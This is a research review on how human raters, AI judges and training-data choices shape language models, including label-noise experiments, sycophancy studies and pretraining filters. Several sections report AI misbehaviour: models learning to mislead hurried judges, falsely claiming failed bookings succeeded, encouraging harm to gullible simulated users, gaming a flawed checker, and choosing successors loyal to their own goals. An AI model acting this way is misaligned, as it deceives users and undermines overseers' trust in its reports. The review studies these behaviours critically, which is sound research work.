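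The second dataset, from HelpSteer2, does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first annotation on every item as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. They found differences between these constructed raters, but an improvement on this dataset is weak evidence that the method identified reliable people.

In this method, a rater is "reliable" if they are likely to match the inferred consensus, so a careful rater with unusual values can score as badly as a careless one. Huang and colleagues describe the inferred preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but training still uses it as the target.

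### Letting a model correct the labels

A more direct remedy is to reverse labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and then flipped every label that contradicted its predictions, 25% of the total. They then used DPO to train one 3-billion-parameter policy on the original labels and another on the altered ones. The policy trained on the original labels beat the starting model in 51.0% of comparisons, and the one trained on the altered labels did so in 55.7%. For a dataset of Reddit summaries, flipping 20% of labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. With 4,000 test prompts, the improvement on HH-RLHF is well beyond sampling error, but the improvement on Reddit summaries is not.

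The HH-RLHF result fits the SEAL audit's finding that many labels that persistently conflict with a reward model's predictions may be mistakes. The result doesn't establish that the altered labels are closer to what people want, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, judged the comparisons. Relabelling also makes the data more uniform. If raters favour an answer style 70% of the time and the reward model learns that preference, relabelling will flip the other 30% of labels. Every label in the new dataset will then favour that style, whether the minority made mistakes or had a different taste.

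The same process would strengthen a systematic bias. If most raters tend to prefer responses that agree with a user's mistake, the process could reverse the labels of raters who preferred a response that corrected it. To find out how many of the reversals fixed a wrong label, a developer would need new judgements of those pairs from people who could see neither the original label nor the reversed one.

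The main result of Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues is that combining AI labels with human labels for 6 to 7% of the data can match or beat full human labelling. However, they used the altered labels as the human ground truth throughout, including for the corrections that were supposed to come from humans. The experiment therefore shows that their method recovers the altered labels from a small share of corrections, but it is much weaker evidence that the method can match the original raters.

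### Errors in checkable rewards

Some rewards come from a program that compares a mathematical answer with a reference. A wrong label is easier to define here than in preference data, but researchers have still reached conflicting conclusions about the effects of wrong labels.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier claim that models learn well even when every reference answer is wrong. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier dataset were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, which the model itself had produced. On MATH-500, a standard set of problems, the model scored 9 points lower than it did after training on correct answers. Averaged over several tests, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong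 answers to 9.8 points with 100%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies, including one by Lv and colleagues with an apparently opposite result. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with no rewards reversed. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions.

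Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict mainly to the type of error. Reversing the reward for a question rewards every wrong answer to it, and these answers may have little in common. Zhu and Kang instead rewarded the mistakes their model already tended to make. During training, it earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than another model earned on correct ones, which suggests training was reinforcing tendencies the model already had.

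The type of error can't be the whole explanation, though. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used the model's own mistakes, replacing correct reference answers with its most frequent wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the references wrong as they did with clean ones. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama models deteriorated when 50% or more were wrong, and so did Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles.

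Rahman and colleagues point to a model's earlier training, and they tested this explanation by changing that training. They further pretrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained it on demonstrations with written-out reasoning. The resulting model could learn with 70% of references wrong, which the standard version could not. Differences in prior training may also help explain the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B, since a 30% error rate alone should only slow learning.

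The results also differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The Qwen model in the 40% test lost about 4 points, and Zhu and Kang report a loss of more than 3 points on the same benchmark with 50% wrong answers. One can describe a loss of this size as either robustness or damage. MATH-500 is a poor test of what Qwen models learn from feedback. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the benchmark's problems from partial text, probably because it had seen them in pretraining, and that even random rewards raised the model's score by 21 points.

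An error that the policy can trigger in any answer is far more dangerous than the errors above. In a controlled arithmetic test that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 86% to below 1%. A rater's bias toward a confident tone could work the same way if the policy can produce that tone in any answer.

Zhu and Kang also tested real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on the corrected ones. These models were much larger than those in most flip experiments, so size alone did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

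### Strong models with weak supervisors

A model that is more capable than its rater may avoid repeating the rater's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this by replacing the human rater with a weaker model. A stronger model trained on the weaker model's labels could outperform the weaker model, although it also copied some of its errors.

A strong pretrained model already represents many of the patterns a task requires, so mostly correct labels can direct it to the appropriate one. Scattered mistakes don't fit that pattern, and the model may not learn them. But if the mistakes follow a rule, as when a supervisor marks every confidently written answer as correct, a capable model can learn that rule as easily as the intended one.

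*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. For one class of problems, under certain assumptions, the strong model beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. For classification, the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and the strong model can overfit the teacher's mistakes if it trains for too long.

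This offers some support for letting a reward model correct its raters, since a student that disagrees with its teacher can be right. But the guarantee depends on assumptions that a developer can't easily check with human preferences. A weaker model's errors may also differ from a person's. If raters hold a misconception that also appears in the text the strong model learned from, the model's prior knowledge would reinforce their mistake.

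### Artificial errors and real raters

Experimenters flip labels in datasets that already contain errors. If 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels raises the error rate to 38%. The model trained on the "clean" labels has already lost some accuracy to the original errors, so comparing it with a model trained on the flipped labels doesn't measure that loss.

Most artificial flips are also independent of one another, whereas a rater who misreads an instruction may repeat the mistake on hundreds of pairs, and raters who consult the same chatbot share its errors. Some newer experiments come closer to these systematic errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), for example, includes a test that flips labels according to length to create a bias towards shorter answers, though the experimenter still chooses the bias in advance. Real raters also keep judging as the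 policy changes, so its new answers can expose weaknesses in their judgment that the first batch did not.

The database experiment avoids several of these problems because it compares real mistakes with careful corrections. Someone could do the same for chatbot answers by having careful raters relabel answers that hurried raters had labeled, then training a policy on each set of labels. In the database study, one person corrected each query and another checked it, with only two conflicts to resolve. Careful raters would disagree far more often about tone or harm, so the "corrected" labels would depend on whom the developer asked.

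## Experiments that change who judges and what the judge can check

Flipping labels shows how much damage errors do, but not what happens when different people do the judging. Researchers have studied this by training models on ratings from different groups and by replacing the human judges with a model. They have also studied judges who had too little time or information to check an answer.

### Training on different groups' ratings

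Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering. The researchers told it to write some answers as an empathetic person and others as someone who believes in patriarchy, so raters had large differences to judge.

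According to the paper, the odds of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were about 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants. The differences in probability are smaller. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, an otherwise similar man has about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a liberal corresponds to about 56% for a conservative, and a 50% chance for a White participant corresponds to about 59% for a Black participant.

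Country made no significant difference on any of the five scales. Seven of the 70 comparisons between groups were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, so the weaker results, including both results for conservatives, need to be replicated.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered average toxicity by 3.5 points out of 100. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 4.9 percentage points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6 percentage points.

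Conservatives and Black participants gave higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. This can happen because DPO trains a model on which answers a group rates above others, so scoring every answer generously doesn't affect what the model learns.

The scores for the trained models also came from GPT-4o-mini, not from people. A higher score means that a model's answers better matched GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to one group's standard than another's. Black participants might have preferred the model trained on Black participants' ratings, but the study did not test this. Two experts checked 50 of the automated scores and agreed with them 85% of the time. Random scoring errors would mostly make differences between models harder to detect, but a consistent bias towards one style of reassurance could by itself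 create a difference of 4 or 5 points.

Another limitation is the sample of raters, which included 138 Black participants who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The effect was consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same pool of people, so their agreement doesn't show that another 138 participants would produce the same effect. Training models on ratings from two random samples of a single group would show how large a difference chance can produce.

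#### Agreement within groups

Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity ratings, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. An alpha of 0.4 means disagreement was 60% of what chance would produce. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns an average of ratings from women who often disagree, and many individual women may prefer the model trained on men's ratings.

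Each person rated only five answers, once each, so the data can't show whether raters were careless or held different values. The alphas also come from toxicity ratings, while the political and ethnic comparisons used ratings of emotional awareness.

The models may have mostly learned to tell hostile answers from kind ones, rather than a very specific idea of emotional awareness. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, compared with 8.3 points for training on emotional-awareness ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models could have learned to tell hostile answers from kind ones from any group's ratings.

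### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

Ali and colleagues report that a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a binary scale (4.4 points out of 100), and that keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than a majority vote (8.4 points). They conclude that technical choices matter even more than who rates, but only the effect of the vote is clearly larger than the differences between groups of raters. The effect of the scale is about as large as those differences.

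For the comparison of scales, the researchers made the coarser ones by merging categories in the five-point ratings. The binary version dropped every neutral rating, so it had less data. It also merged "agree" with "strongly agree", which removed any preference between answers with those two ratings. The experiment therefore shows the effect of discarding detail after collecting it. It did not test how people respond to different scales, and raters given only two options from the start might have judged differently.

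The methods for handling disagreement also left very different amounts of data. The label counts below are calculated from the number of answers and ratings in the study, and the last is an estimate.

| Method | Labels | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 1,761 | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 15.8 |
| Keep one rater's rating per answer | 1,761 | 14.6 |
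| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating gave the model about three times as many labels as a majority vote did, but the extra labels can't fully explain its better results. Averaging produced as few labels as voting and worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

Majority voting probably did little better than using a single rater because there was often no majority. Each answer had about three raters and five possible ratings, so all three raters could easily choose different ones, in which case the method picked a rating at random.

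The paper takes the results as evidence that disagreement among raters contains information about safety, and that majority voting weakens alignment by suppressing minority views. But averaging also hides disagreement, since an answer that everyone rates 3 gets the same average as one that half the raters rate 1 and half rate 5. Keeping one rater's judgment per answer preserves minority views in roughly their original proportions, yet it did slightly worse than majority voting. The results support using information from every rater, but they don't show that preserving dissent makes a model safer.

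### What the raters are for

The right way to handle disagreement depends on why the developer asked people for their judgements, so a lower toxicity score also can't settle which method to use. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, which means their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree with it. Each role calls for different raters and a different treatment of their judgements.

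| Role | Suitable raters | Is agreement between raters a good check? | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | One verdict per item usually suffices |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Yes | One verdict per item usually suffices |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Keep the proportions |
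| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | No | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a common starting point |

InstructGPT's raters mostly had the first role. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected contractors who agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers mostly let the raters for HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classifies this approach as gathering evidence. A developer who pools such datasets mixes judgments meant to match the researchers' preferences with the raters' own views of what is helpful and harmless.

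Men and women rated toxicity differently, and how a developer should respond depends on the raters' role. If raters are supposed to apply a company's policy, at least one group is misapplying it, and the company should clarify its instructions. If they are evidence of a community's standards, the developer should keep both views in proportion to the population. If they hold authority, a fair majority vote may be legitimate even when it leaves the model somewhat more toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard. Ali and colleagues' participants would be poorly suited to holding authority, since 44% were aged 18 to 30 and only 19% were conservative. Giving more weight to "reliable" raters suits factual questions, but it would wrongly reduce the influence of dissenters who hold authority.

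One objection is that contractors can hardly have authority over a company that pays them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and accept their decisions, and that a developer could likewise set up a process and not interfere with it. The comparison holds only if the developer commits in advance to accepting the result. The developer would also have to choose a voting rule deliberately instead of accepting the Borda count that ordinary reward modelling applies by default.

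Coyne's argument is philosophical and rests partly on how developers describe their own methods, but one of its claims would be easy to test. OpenAI told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standard. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little. Researchers could give three similar groups the same answers and ask one what the company would want, another what most people would think, and the third what the model should be allowed to write. If agreement rose within each group, some of the apparent noise in existing data would come from the vague instructions.

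Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities. The designers could decide on tone, experts could check a medication dose, a sample of the community could judge offensiveness, and a representative body could decide how the model handles political controversies. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) separates, on a small scale, two qualities that a single question about which answer was "better" would have mixed. In the study, 100 university students saw a model's answer beside a real user's answer to the same question. They chose which one looked more like a real user's work and, separately, which one they would like or endorse.

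Separate judgements still have to guide a single model, so someone must decide how much each quality counts. Coyne acknowledges this and points out that existing methods already weight the qualities implicitly.

### Replacing people with a model

With AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater in individual comparisons, but people still set the standard. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Coyne describes this as a mixture of roles. The principles extend the designers' judgement, while the model draws on its pretraining text to decide what a word such as "harmful" covers. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public selects the principles, but a model still interprets them.

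Early studies suggested that training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback, or better, and cost much less. Coyne cites work from 2024 for this, and models have improved greatly since. But the studies measured benchmark scores, and when another model does the scoring, it may have the same biases as the model that gave the feedback.

People and models also make different kinds of mistakes. If human raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of nine about 90%. If a model is right 85% of the time but makes the same mistakes each time it sees the same comparison, asking it nine times still gives 85%. A developer who can afford only one label per comparison would therefore get better labels from the model, but one who can pay nine people would get better labels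 from them. The nine people lose this advantage if they share a bias or consult the same chatbot. Experts can correct mistakes that crowds share, but they cost more, and expertise in medicine or law doesn't determine what tone an answer should have.

Developers can also divide the labeling between humans and AI, as in the RLTHF experiments, where humans corrected a small share of the AI labels. This requires a way to find the labels that are likely to be wrong. Checking only those the model is unsure about may miss some errors, because a model can be confident about a mistake it always makes.

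#### Agreement as a measure of quality

Researchers often judge AI feedback by its agreement with human feedback, but they sometimes judge human raters by their agreement with a model too. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early system for simulating human feedback, five student authors labelled a shared set of comparisons and kept 25 on which most of them agreed, to use in screening raters. During the project, they also compared each rater's choices with GPT-4's. If low agreement with a model counts against a rater, the remaining human labels will be closer to the model's, and a later comparison will overstate how well the model matches people.

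Forced choices can also distort the comparison. Human preference data rarely include an option for no preference, so a tie can look like a disagreement between a person and a model. About 18% of AlpacaFarm's recorded preferences were only for a "slightly better" answer, and some pairs differed in little more than punctuation, but the researchers treated these like any other preference during training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) offers a way to compare people, reward models and language models that allows each to be indifferent between two answers.

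A recent comparison suggests that people may prefer an AI judge for reasons other than accuracy. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) reports seven surveys in which participants evaluated how well a human annotator and an AI annotator identified, explained and corrected language that demeans disabled people. Participants rated the human slightly higher at identifying such language in six of the seven surveys, and the AI higher at correcting it in six of the seven. Asked which annotator they preferred overall, 44% chose the AI, 23% the human, and 33% had no preference.

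The researchers suggest that participants found the AI's annotations more coherent, better formatted or easier to interpret. If so, a developer who asked only for an overall preference would conclude that the AI was the better judge, although the human was slightly better at spotting the problem. The study did not train a model on either set of annotations, so it doesn't show which would have produced the better model.

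### Judges who cannot check the answer

Presentation matters most when a judge can't tell whether an answer is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's judgement in that situation. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

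After RLHF, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although accuracy had barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 30 to 47% of the wrong outputs before training and 48 to 70% afterwards, depending on the task and reward. With one of the two reward models for the reading task, their verdicts after training were wrong 59% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

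The judges were at least as careful after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its programs were harder to read but could pass the simple tests that judges wrote.

The reward largely explains the programming result. In a pilot study, judges usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Training therefore favoured code that looked correct to a hurried judge. When they rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled judges far less often.

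#### What a re-examination found

Wen and colleagues presented the behaviour as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with that claim. In the reading task, the policy received only the beginning of each passage during training. For about 86 to 88% of questions, this part didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without any of the passage.

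The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer most questions correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers. Training could still reward a persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

They then gave both models the full passages, replaced the policy with a newer one that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

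Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as realistic, since raters with little time can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting the judge, but it doesn't justify cutting the policy's text, which made an honest, correct answer impossible in most cases. The re-examination restored the passage to the judge and the policy at the same time, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

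Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. The programming task had milder flaws. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and programs had a tight length limit. The original human results still show that answers can win more approval without being more accurate, but they are weak evidence that RLHF normally produces such answers when the model has the information it needs.

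### Users who reward harmful answers

Even a judge with enough information may reward the wrong answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. It talked to users about personal problems, risky choices and politics, and tried to book travel for them. Other language models played the users and predicted their feedback.

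Training repeatedly made the kinds of answer that earned approval more common, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking task, the tool failed but users could not see the error. They tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

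Not every user would reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give the others appropriate advice. In other experiments, this happened even when the descriptions did not call users gullible.

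A small group of raters affects an ordinary reward model differently. If nothing in the prompt indicates who will judge an answer, a 2% minority has little influence on the model. But if the prompt reveals who the user is, the model can learn a separate response for that kind of user. Feedback from the other 98% doesn't prevent this, because it concerns different prompts. Adding sensible users would therefore make the average behaviour look better without correcting the problem.

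Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in human preference data about safety had little effect on the harmful therapy answers, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve results on standard safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it rated as harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, which the AI judge was less likely to flag as harmful.

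The experiment used simulated users rather than real people. The researchers instructed these users to reward certain harmful answers, and they describe one setting, in which harmful advice leads to a good experience, as unrealistic. The results show how training can lead a model to exploit such users if they exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

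Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge an answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the lead researchers on the simulated-user study, draw the same distinction. They consider the evidence on paid raters weak but say that optimising for user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in released products.

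### People who rate flattery as better

The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because researchers told them to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real people prefer an answer that takes their side. In the first of two randomised experiments, 804 participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person whom most human judges had considered in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either supported that person's behaviour or agreed with the human judges. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had adjusted to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

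Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 62% and 28%.

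Even a 9% difference in ratings could matter in training. If ratings are approximately normal, with the spread implied by the live experiment's confidence interval, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference for agreement that optimisation amplified in the earlier sycophancy example. The comparison is loose, because each participant rated only one chatbot, and people who saw both answers side by side might notice the flattery. Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model on these ratings.

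A judge in this situation can't easily check the answer. The chatbot is given only one side of the conflict, and the user rating its answer is the person least likely to provide the other side. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so its answers gave users less reason to doubt their own account.

Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people who write the prompt themselves will reward agreement more than independent raters do. Cheng and colleagues' results don't clearly support this. On a seven-point scale, the difference in rated quality was 0.64 for imagined conflicts and 0.46 for participants' own, the opposite of the conjectured pattern. But the first experiment used a single written answer and the second an extended conversation, and participants in the first imagined themselves as the user, so they were not fully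 independent raters. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by showing the same conversations to the people who had them and to strangers, then training a model on each set of ratings.

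## Experiments with selected training text

Raters can only choose among answers that a model already gives, and those answers depend on the text it learned from. Developers choose the model's demonstrations and filter its pretraining text, and some now have other models write new documents for it to train on. Researchers can measure how these choices affect behaviour by training models that differ only in their training text.

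### A thousand demonstrations

OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform with only 1,000. They fine-tuned (further trained) a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA family on these examples, which totaled about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference data.

The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Another 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts, but answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. On Stack Exchange, users' votes were a good guide to such answers. On Reddit, the most popular replies were often jokes, so the researchers chose the Reddit examples by hand.

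Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, came from a different pretrained model, so this result doesn't show that demonstrations work better than RLHF. Alpaca is a better comparison because it started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA. It learned from 52,000 machine-generated examples, yet raters tended to prefer LIMA.

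Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. LIMA could hold a conversation even though its 1,000 training examples included none, and adding 30 hand-written dialogues greatly improved this ability. Refusing harmful requests was harder to teach with so few examples. With 13 relevant demonstrations, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

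"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the effect of quality on its own by training one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded both models on a six-point scale, and the one trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. The filters removed badly rated answers, but also short ones and those written in the first person. Some of the improvement may therefore come from style, or from ChatGPT's tendency to rate longer answers higher.

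Later work accepted that a few demonstrations can set a model's style, but rejected the stronger claim that training after pretraining adds almost nothing else. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task. On school mathematics, the task-trained model was much more accurate, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers even though many were wrong. LIMA's own results also rest on overall preferences, so they could have hidden a similar gap in ability.

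*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what a model gains from alignment training and added it to a base model. The resulting model was safe and non-toxic but still trailed the fully trained model in mathematics and truthfulness. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis's original terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", were too vague to settle the debate. Some supporters had pointed to how few examples a model needs, others to how few of its parameters must change, and others to what a good prompt can do without training.

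### Whose writing passes a quality filter

A developer can choose 1,000 demonstrations by hand, but a pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer trains a small classifier to help select them. The classifier learns to distinguish a sample of text that someone has called good from a sample of ordinary web text. It then scores every document in the corpus, and the developer keeps those that most resemble the good sample.

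This procedure doesn't specify what makes the good sample good, so the classifier may learn to recognise careful argument, or equally a topic, a dialect or a typical length. Suppose that, in a set of equally informative documents, 10% are in a dialect that is rare in the good sample. If the filter keeps 10% of the dialect documents and 40% of the rest, the dialect's share of the training text falls from 10% to under 3%. Raters who later judge the model's answers will seldom see that dialect, so they can't do much to restore it.

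*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. It argues that every method of selecting text adopts some view of whose language is good, and it relates these views to older prejudices, such as the stigma against people who speak English as a second language. It also connects GPT-3's tendency to produce misinformation with a filter that may not distinguish reliable news sources from unreliable ones. A separate study it cites, Gao (2021), found that filtering aggressively with the GPT-3 method made models worse at other tasks, which suggests that resemblance to admired writing is a poor guide to how useful a text is for training.

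Some newer corpora depend more on test results. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining* that the makers of DCLM, a large collection of web text, tuned it heavily for benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday physical reasoning. This makes the benchmark writers unacknowledged judges of quality. Text that would help a model understand a regional dialect has no special value by this standard unless a benchmark tests that skill.

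### Removing hazardous knowledge

If later training mostly changes how a model uses what it knows, the surest way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to leave the subject out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text and another 50 billion tokens of more selective material.

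Their filter first searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then select which of the others to remove. Running both steps took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. This version also removes harmless biology documents, which the researchers accepted in order to miss less of the material they wanted to filter out.

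The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to recognise a correct answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training. Earlier safeguards of that kind usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless extra training on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of them, called circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same training.

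Even after filtering, the models could answer questions about hazardous information well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

The researchers also added documents with false biology, hoping to confuse the model further. This had no convincing benefit beyond filtering and often raised test scores instead. They suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess well. These tests are vulnerable to guessing. On the original four-choice benchmark, picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so the researchers had to remove many questions before they could measure knowledge.

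### Adding text about how AI systems behave

A word search can find documents about viruses, but no similar list of terms exists for a disposition such as honesty. Tice and colleagues examined writing about AI as a possible source of such dispositions. Pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. A model that learns to predict this text might also learn to associate such behaviour with an "AI assistant", and then produce it when a prompt gives it that role.

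One experiment compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The second was trained without about 9% of the documents, a filter that removed most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The last two kept all the original text, and each received about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or 1% of its training data. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems facing a high-stakes decision behaved badly, while in the other's they considered the bad option and chose the good one.

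The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, such as building a successor loyal to the AI's developers or one loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training on demonstrations or preferences.

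| Pretraining text | Scenarios used for the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
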